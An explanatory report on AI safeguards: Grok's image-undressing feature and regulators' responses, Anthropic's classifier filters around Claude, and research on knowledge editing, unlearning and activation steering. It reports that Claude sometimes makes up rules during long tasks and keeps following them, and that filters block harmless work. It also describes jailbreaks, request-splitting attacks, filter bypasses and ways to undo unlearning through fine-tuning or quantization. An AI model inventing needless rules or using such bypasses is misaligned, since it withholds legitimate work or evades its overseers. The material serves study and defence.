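Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on X. Some users undressed real people in photographs with it, without their consent, according to an AFP report carried in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

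X at first pointed to its rules for users and left the feature unchanged. It said that it removed illegal content and suspended offending accounts, and that anyone who used Grok to make unlawful images would face consequences (Gamereactor, *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*). By 15 January 2026, X had told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that it had taken measures to stop people from creating intimate images with the Grok account (Ofcom, 2026).

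The restrictions had obvious gaps. Limiting a feature to paying users means fewer people can misuse it, but those who pay get the same feature as before. Blocking requests affects everyone, but users had got past earlier blocks by rewording their requests. The Media Leader, citing The Verge, wrote that after the January changes it was still easy to get Grok to undress women.

Regional restrictions depend only on the user's location, although laws against such images are meant to protect the person in the photograph. The Media Leader pointed out that a paying user in a country where the images are legal could, in theory, still make one of a person living where they are illegal.

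None of these restrictions requires changing the model's weights. X's statement to Ofcom concerned only the Grok account on X, so it doesn't show that the same limits applied in the standalone app, on Grok's website or through the API. A check built into X does not run in a separate app unless xAI adds it there, and requests from an API customer's software don't have to pass through X.

In October 2026 Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article doesn't say when Reuters ran its tests, so they don't show whether the latest restrictions work.

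### The British and European investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an answer by 9 January. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images and protected British users from them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain.

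Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act generally covers an image made by a chatbot only if the chatbot searched the internet to make it, users can share it with one another on the service, or it is pornographic. Pornographic images require age checks. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Its main powers would apply only on X, even though the same model could produce the same image in both places.

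Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation on 3 February. It covers both companies and the development and use of Grok, including whether the companies had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Ofcom's case was still open in mid-October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings against the company.

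The European Commission first ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission is mainly investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining whether X submitted a special risk report before adding Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

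Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. She argues that X should have included the chatbot because each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or closely tied to it. The Commission had not decided the case as of 3 December 2026, when she wrote.

The day before, the AI Act's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, had taken effect across the EU. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed firm enforcement of the old ones. The ban does close a gap like the British one, because it applies to AI systems on the EU market whether or not users share the images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual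 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists "safe prompt design" and abuse detection as examples. A system prompt can therefore help a company comply with the law, although the model may not always follow the prompt. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

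## Claude: filters around unchanged weights

Users got past X's blocks on Grok by rewording their requests. Anthropic has built two generations of filters for its Claude models, called *Constitutional Classifiers*, that are meant to withstand such attempts. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic first developed the filters to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

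### Written rules and two checks

The first version of the filters started from a list of written rules called the "constitution" (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The rules specify kinds of text to block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the rules on what to allow, the filters would block far too many ordinary questions.

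A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and fine-tune two more language models on the whole collection to serve as the filters. The weights of the Claude model that answers users don't change. If a new danger appears, the company can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain only the filters.

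One filter checks the request before Claude answers, and the other checks the answer as Claude produces it. After every token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it is produced, as usual, but the software cannot take back what they have already read. During one trial, the filter worked, but a programming error let the product release up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

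In that trial, about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. No attack in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

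The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 attacks of kinds excluded from its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 percent of them by itself and 95 percent with the filters. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and by more on chemistry questions. They added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The 95 percent figure covers a fixed set of attacks, and a determined person can keep inventing new ones. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that one participant in a bug bounty had found a universal jailbreak.

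### Reading the model's activations

Further testing exposed a weakness in using two separate filters. Some attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and others made the model disguise its answer, so neither filter had enough information to detect the harm. But these attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another.

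In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one filter that checks the answer together with the request. This filter needed 50 percent more computing than the pair, so they later put a check in front of it that needs much less. The check, called a *probe*, reads activations that Claude already computes. Unlike activation steering, it does not change the activations, but both methods require access to the running model.

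In simplified form, the probe computes

$$s_t = u \cdot h_t + b, \qquad q_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar{s}_t}}$$

Here *h* is the activations from all layers at token *t*, and *u* and *b* are numbers the probe learned from examples. The term $\bar{s}$ is the average of the scores *s* over the last 16 tokens, and *q* is the estimated probability of harm. Once deployed, the probe uses a running average instead of the 16-token window.

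The averaging prevents one odd word from stopping an answer. A token with a score of 3 would by itself give a probability of 95 percent, but if the 15 tokens before it each scored −3, the average is about −2.6 and the probability is 7 percent. The method also needs very little computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

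In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the larger filter. The verdict combines their two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter. The researchers ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the filter, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system increases computation by roughly 1 percent.

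| Design | Computing cost, with the old pair as 100 | Serious breaches found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

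A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The drop in computation is large and clear. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found one breach in 198,000 attempts when the old pair's rate would have produced only about four, and because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design, although experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the design in the third row.

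Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent. That figure compares the new 0.05 percent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a different set of filters and was measured differently. In the researchers' own comparison, the share of flagged traffic fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent.

### Five thousand false alarms

Suppose 10 million requests reach a filter and 100 of them are harmful. The filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

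$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.0005 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx 0.019$$

or less than one in fifty. The proportion is so low because harmful requests are so rare. With the same filter and 10,000 harmful requests among the 10 million, about two in three flagged requests would be harmful. If the filter instead wrongly flagged 0.38 percent of harmless requests, it would stop about 38,000 of them.

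The two rates in the example come from different systems. The 95 percent comes from the 2025 test, and the 0.05 percent is the share of all requests that the 2026 system flagged, whether or not they were harmful. No experiment has measured both rates for one system on real traffic.

Five harmful requests still get through. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

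### One model sold as two

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted. The company repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model.

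The filters can affect work they are not meant to block. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long computing tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, although their weights are identical. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity filters had been triggered. Yet the tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and mathematical proofs. Chance may also account for some of the gap, because each score has a standard error of about two points.

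Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. Fable 5.2, which shares its model with Mythos 5.2, triggered about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

### When another model answers

Instead of refusing a flagged request to Fable, the software can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tell the user, as DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes. With Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 handles flagged cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 handles biology. This softens the effect of a false alarm, since most of the 5,000 people in the example would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer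 than 5 percent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this rate is not comparable with the 0.05 percent.

For the first days after Fable 5's launch, restrictions hidden from users could alter its answers to some questions about language-model research, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models. It withdrew the restrictions on 10 June and called the secrecy a mistake. It then revised the system card to describe a safeguard that switches to an Opus model instead.

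Users can misjudge the cause of a bad answer even when filters are visible. An Anthropic manager told users that Claude sometimes makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. The company recommends asking Claude to review those rules and drop the unnecessary ones. This changes the context, whereas correcting a filter's false alarm requires a better filter.

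Passing a request on can also weaken security. In one set of tests, attackers tried to make Fable 5.1 carry out harmful instructions, and the filters sent 64 percent of the requests to another model. According to figures from Anthropic that paddo reports, every successful attack came from the fallback model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers Fable gave itself. This comparison is biased in Fable's favor, because the filters had already removed the most suspicious requests. But Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 with its fallback was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, since the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

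### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's filters and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to block access for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

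The suspension changed only access, but it also affected customers who had bought the model through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where access had to be restored separately and somewhat later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their model names, aliases and fallback settings in case a product still pointed to a suspended model.

Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The weights very probably stayed the same. Anthropic announced no change to them, although it did not explicitly rule one out. The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) that the company had added the filter instead of changing the model.

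Some users nevertheless thought that Anthropic had made the model worse. When the benchmark group BridgeMind repeated its coding tests, the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid*. BridgeMind blamed the filters for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. This fits Anthropic's warning that the new filter would flag more harmless coding requests. But nobody has independently confirmed the scores, and worse weights could also have lowered them, so the test cannot show that the weights were unchanged.

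The new filter's practical benefit is harder to judge, because Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the vulnerability. That includes Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests. The filter may therefore stop people from using Fable for this task without stopping them from doing it with Claude.

### Buying Claude through Amazon or Google

The filters very probably apply to Fable on other companies' clouds too. Without them, a customer of Amazon or Google would in effect get Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5.1 e Mythos 5.1 sono più sicuri e rispettano l'AI Act* reports that Fable 5.1 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that requests to write exploit code go automatically to Opus models instead. It mentions no exception for those clouds.

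It is less clear who operates the filters there, and whether another model always answers a flagged request or the request is sometimes just refused. This matters to the bank in the earlier example because an assistant that works well with Anthropic's own service might stop answering on another cloud. Anthropic also planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on all three clouds from autumn 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, this system keeps customer data on infrastructure the customer controls while still guarding against misuse. The plan shows that Anthropic wants safeguards to cover cloud customers, but it doesn't explain how the existing filters work on each cloud. Hosts may also add their own filters.

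### Is safety a property of the model?

Critics are right that filters leave the dangerous capability in place. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model. Anthropic can give a vetted customer these abilities without new training, and a thief who copied the weights would get them too.

An ordinary customer, by contrast, cannot remove the filters, because both they and the weights are on servers the customer doesn't control. The customer has to get requests past the filters instead, which can be difficult. According to paddo, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and failed. It obtained four only by also using a second, weaker model.

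The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends on the context in which people use it. A request to find vulnerabilities in a program, for instance, can look the same whether it comes from an owner who wants to repair it or a criminal who wants to break in. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour controls outside the model. Anthropic's arrangement partly fits this reasoning, since it gives Mythos to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

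Fable's filters evaluate the conversation, not the person's identity or intentions, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Even a filter outside the model can therefore lack the context that Narayanan and Kapoor consider decisive.

The 2025 experiments support the preference for outside controls more directly. On a sample of attacks from the bug bounty, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16 percent of the time. Safety training lowered this rate only to 14 percent, and adding both filters lowered it to 0.5 percent. People had designed these attacks to get past safeguards, often by making a question sound innocent, so the small effect of safety training does not carry over to ordinary requests.

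But the weights also matter. Mythos 5.1 refused some requests that the fallback models answered. A company that relies on filters still has to decide which model answers when a filter is triggered, and that model's behavior depends on its own training.

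## Editing, unlearning and steering: experiments on the model itself

Anthropic's filters leave the dangerous abilities in Claude's weights. Researchers have looked for ways to change the model itself without retraining it from scratch. These include knowledge editing, activation steering and *unlearning*, which tries to remove a whole subject from the weights. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than ten billion weights, far smaller than the largest commercial models.

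### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model stores a fact such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran the model three times on the same sentence. In the first, normal run, it produced "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", and the model tended to stop producing that answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its value from the normal run. If the answer came back, that activation carried much of the information.

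The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the layer's *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention.

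The feed-forward part contains two matrices, or grids of weights. The first turns a token's activations into a list of numbers, the *key*. The second, *W*, turns the key into another list, the *value*, which the layer adds to the token's activations. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a lookup table in which the key for "Pierre Curie" retrieves what the model associates with him. However, the facts do not have separate entries, because they all share the same weights.

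Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), chooses a new value for one key and calculates the change to *W* that produces it with the least disturbance to the other keys:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*W*′ is the edited matrix, *k*\* is the subject's key, and *v*\* is the value that leads to the new answer. The model now retrieves *Wk*\*, so the correction needed is *v*\* − *Wk*\*. *C* is a matrix that summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, and ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that *W*′*k*\* equals *v*\* exactly.

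Suppose keys have only two numbers and the subject's key is (1, 1). In ordinary text the first number is typically ten times as large as the second, so *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After the edit, a key of (1, 0) receives about 1 percent of the correction and a key of (0, 1) about 99 percent. Without *C*, each would receive half. The formula therefore protects the combinations of numbers that ordinary text uses most, but the edit can also change a rarer subject with a similar key.

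In one experiment, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field in the model from physics to medicine. To find *k*\*, they placed each of 50 short random texts before his name and averaged the keys at the name's last token. To find *v*\*, they adjusted the value until the model completed "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine", with a penalty for changing how it completed "Pierre Curie is a". The formula then gave the new matrix in one step.

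The edited model wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and, in another passage, that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, though the edit had not mentioned a vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model fills in plausible details with no basis in evidence. The model still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. MEND, a rival method that trains a second network to predict the weight change, moved Millikan to medicine as well.

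In tests on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one almost every time, and 96.4 percent of the time when the researchers reworded the question. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false facts just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent. The standard for success was low, though, because an edit passed even if a third answer was more probable than both.

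ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change which landmark it names for Seattle. Changing that requires another edit. Its successor, MEMIT, can make thousands of edits together. AlphaEdit limits changes to the weight matrix to directions that barely affect what the matrix already stores.

### Related facts that stay the same

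In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. For example, when Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence changed too. They edited models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and counted only edits that had worked and related questions the model could answer beforehand, so a wrong answer was unlikely to be due to a gap in what the model knew before the edit.

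The six tests included logical consequences, questions that combined the new fact with another, and facts that should have stayed the same. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent. The edited models did well when a question used another name for the same person. Logical consequences were harder, especially for famous subjects. After editing with ROME, the model GPT-J got 53.8 percent of them right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. A model stores many facts about a famous person or place, and one edit may require changes to dozens of them.

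In a sample of wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME, only about a fifth repeated the old fact, 45 percent were evasions such as "unknown", and the rest were new errors.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes that an edit to one fact tends to change another if their *gradients* point the same way. A fact's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that fact more likely. An edit can therefore change a logically unrelated fact but fail to change one that follows directly from the edited fact.

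Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact at the start of the context, after the words "Imagine that". This outperformed ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. An operator who controls the context may therefore find a sentence in the prompt easier and more effective than an edit. This doesn't help a provider that wants the correction to be in the weights themselves.

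### Lower success under realistic tests

Early studies also overstated how often models got the edited fact itself right. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers, one edit at a time. The average success rate on Llama 2 was 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports.

Much of the gap came from the scoring. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when someone asks whom Grete Stern married. Older tests supplied the correct beginning of the answer and checked whether the model continued correctly, a practice called *teacher forcing*. They also ignored everything beyond the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name, which users would notice but the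 older tests would have missed. On Llama 3, letting the model finish its answers lowered ROME's score from 78 to 56 percent.

The 38.5 percent average covers methods with very different success rates. A single edit with ROME succeeded 58.5 percent of the time on Llama 2, while one with GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, succeeded 1.2 percent of the time.

Editing works less well when many edits are made in succession. After 1,000 edits, five of the six methods had an average success rate of 9.3 percent, and ROME's rate was about 0.1 percent. A restricted form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5 percent. The edits also damaged most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. Each new edit can disturb earlier ones because they all alter the same weights.

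Newer methods handle many edits better, but a correct answer still doesn't prove that the old fact is gone. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama 3 model with three recent methods. After AlphaEdit, the strongest of them on this test, the model gave the new answer word for word 78 percent of the time. When the researchers listed the old and new answers as options, the edited models chose the new one much less often than the usual scores had suggested. One model answered "DC Universe" to an open question but went back to the old answer, "New Gods", when given both options. Repeated changes to a fact also left traces that made the changes harder to undo.

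Listing the old answer in the context may by itself make the model more likely to give it, so the test can't measure exactly how much of the old fact remains in the weights. But real products also put documents with outdated facts into the context, so the edited models' weakness matters in practice. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found similar failures when edited models had to handle negation or check whether a statement was true, and concluded that even leading methods often succeed through shortcuts.

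### Edits and fine-tuned copies

A company that fine-tunes all of a model's weights normally saves the result as a separate file. If the base model's weights are *m* and fine-tuning changes them by *Δ*, that file contains *m* + *Δ*. If the provider later edits the base model by adding *E*, the base becomes *m* + *E*, but the company's copy stays *m* + *Δ* until someone edits it too.

In principle, they could just add *E* to it. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) did something similar in the other direction, taking the changes that fine-tuning made to one version of a model and adding them to a newer version. Without further training, the result often performed about as well as a newly fine-tuned model.

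An edit to one fact has less room for error. ROME calculates *E* so that the edited matrix turns *k*\* into exactly *v*\*. If fine-tuning has changed that matrix by *D*, adding *E* makes it turn *k*\* into *v*\* + *Dk*\*, even if the key has stayed the same. The extra term may be harmless, or it may bring back the wrong answer. Calculating a new edit for each copy is safer, but requires access to them all.

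Adapters can be an exception, because software can load a small adapter with whichever base model the host has installed. If the host puts the edited base model under an existing adapter, the edit reaches the product that uses that adapter. The adapter may then work less well, because it was trained to fit the old weights. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) presents a way to train adapters that keep working after the base model is trained further. The method has trouble when the provider pretrains a new model from scratch, because the new weights aren't derived from the old ones.

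A copy made after an edit inherits it, though fine-tuning the copy may remove part of it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) examined 254 combinations of models, editing methods and fine-tuning. In one case, 1,000 edits made to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit had a success rate of 93 percent. Fine-tuning on unrelated reasoning questions reduced this to 50 percent with one kind of adapter and to 24 percent when it updated all the weights.

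Other edits survived almost intact. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning all the weights lowered the success rate only from 99.1 to 98.7 percent. A provider therefore can't rely on a correction lasting in its customers' versions, and fine-tuning a downloaded model may not remove a malicious edit. Edits do seem more fragile than facts from the original training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL's original knowledge stayed fairly stable through the same kinds of training that weakened the edits.

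### Unlearning: removing or hiding

The surest way to remove a subject from a model is to delete the relevant material from the training data and train the model again. The new model has not been trained on that material, although it may still infer some of it from what remains. Because pretraining is expensive, most research on unlearning starts with the finished weights and tries to make the model behave as if it had been retrained without the material.

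These approximate methods usually pursue two goals at once: poor performance on a *forget set* and unchanged performance on a *retain set*. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. In simplified notation, it fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\left\lVert h_w(x_f) - c\,u \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha \left\lVert h_w(x_r) - h_{w_0}(x_r) \right\rVert^2$$

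Here *x*_f is text on the subject to be forgotten, *x*_r is ordinary text, and *h* stands for the activations at a chosen layer. The new weights are *w* and the original ones *w*₀. The first term pushes activations on the subject to be forgotten towards a random direction *u*, scaled by a constant *c*. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets how much that term counts. Later layers then receive meaningless numbers when the subject comes up.

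The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that after RMU, one model scored 31.2 percent on the biology questions and 28.2 percent on cybersecurity. Guessing among four options would yield 25 percent. The model still scored 57.1 percent on a broad test of general knowledge.

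A model can score low on a subject while its weights still hold the information. *Guardrail Baselines* found that changing the prompt, which leaves the weights untouched, also lowered scores on all the hazardous subjects, though less strongly. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and another method with reworded questions and with a few worked examples in the context. These changes could increase accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold.

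### What further training brings back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had really removed that date, the resulting weights would give no clue whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949. In mathematical terms,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the original weights, *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, and *I* the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

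Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised an experiment. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining couldn't teach the model the test answers, so any that returned must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

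Most of the unlearned facts returned after retraining. The researchers used mainly Llama 3 with eight billion weights, and considered only unlearning that had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. For RMU and two other methods, retraining recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy. This recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original's after both have had the same retraining, so scores of 70.4 and 80 percent would give 88 percent. The rate is not adjusted for guessing. If the original scored 80 percent on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of about 31 percent, far below the rates found.

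Information from pretraining also returned more easily than invented birthdays added by fine-tuning. Studies that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Doshi and Stickland recovered almost all of the earlier performance by training on data unrelated to the unlearned subject. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary task might therefore restore the missing knowledge by accident.

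### What lower precision brings back

Someone can undo unlearning without any training at all, just by storing the weights less precisely. This is called *quantization*, and companies use it routinely to run models on cheaper hardware. In a simple form, each weight *w* in a group becomes

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where *N* is the number of bits for each weight and *s* is the distance between the values it can take.

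Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.1, so the old and new weights both become 0.3 and the change disappears. Quantizing to 8 bits rounds to multiples of 0.00625, so the two weights remain different.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how quantization affects models that were supposed to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods that also protected the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. These methods make only tiny changes to the weights so that the rest of the model keeps working, and rounding removes such changes. RMU was not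 among the six methods in the main experiments, so the 83 percent does not apply to it.

Larger changes to the whole model would survive rounding better but would also do more damage to everything else, so the researchers tried confining them to the parts most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

### Distilling a new model

A 2025 paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead uses distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. After unlearning, the teacher's outputs no longer show the unwanted ability, so the student has little opportunity to learn it. If the student starts with random weights, it also doesn't inherit any traces of the ability hidden in the teacher's weights.

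The paper also describes a version that needs less computing, in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with its weights partly overwritten by random noise. More noise makes the removal more durable but gives the student more to relearn. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version withstood retraining as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, and it used 60 to 80 percent as much computing.

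That saving is modest. If the same ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, removing one subject would cost at least $60 million. Tests on artificial tasks cannot show whether the method would work as well on a commercial model, where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Still, the result suggests that durable removal is possible without searching all of the original training data for what to delete.

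### Steering a running model

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the activations in one layer, *v* is a direction associated with some behaviour, and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

To find *v*, researchers collect answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common but keeps any accidental differences, so if all the flattering answers happen to be longer, *v* will partly represent length.

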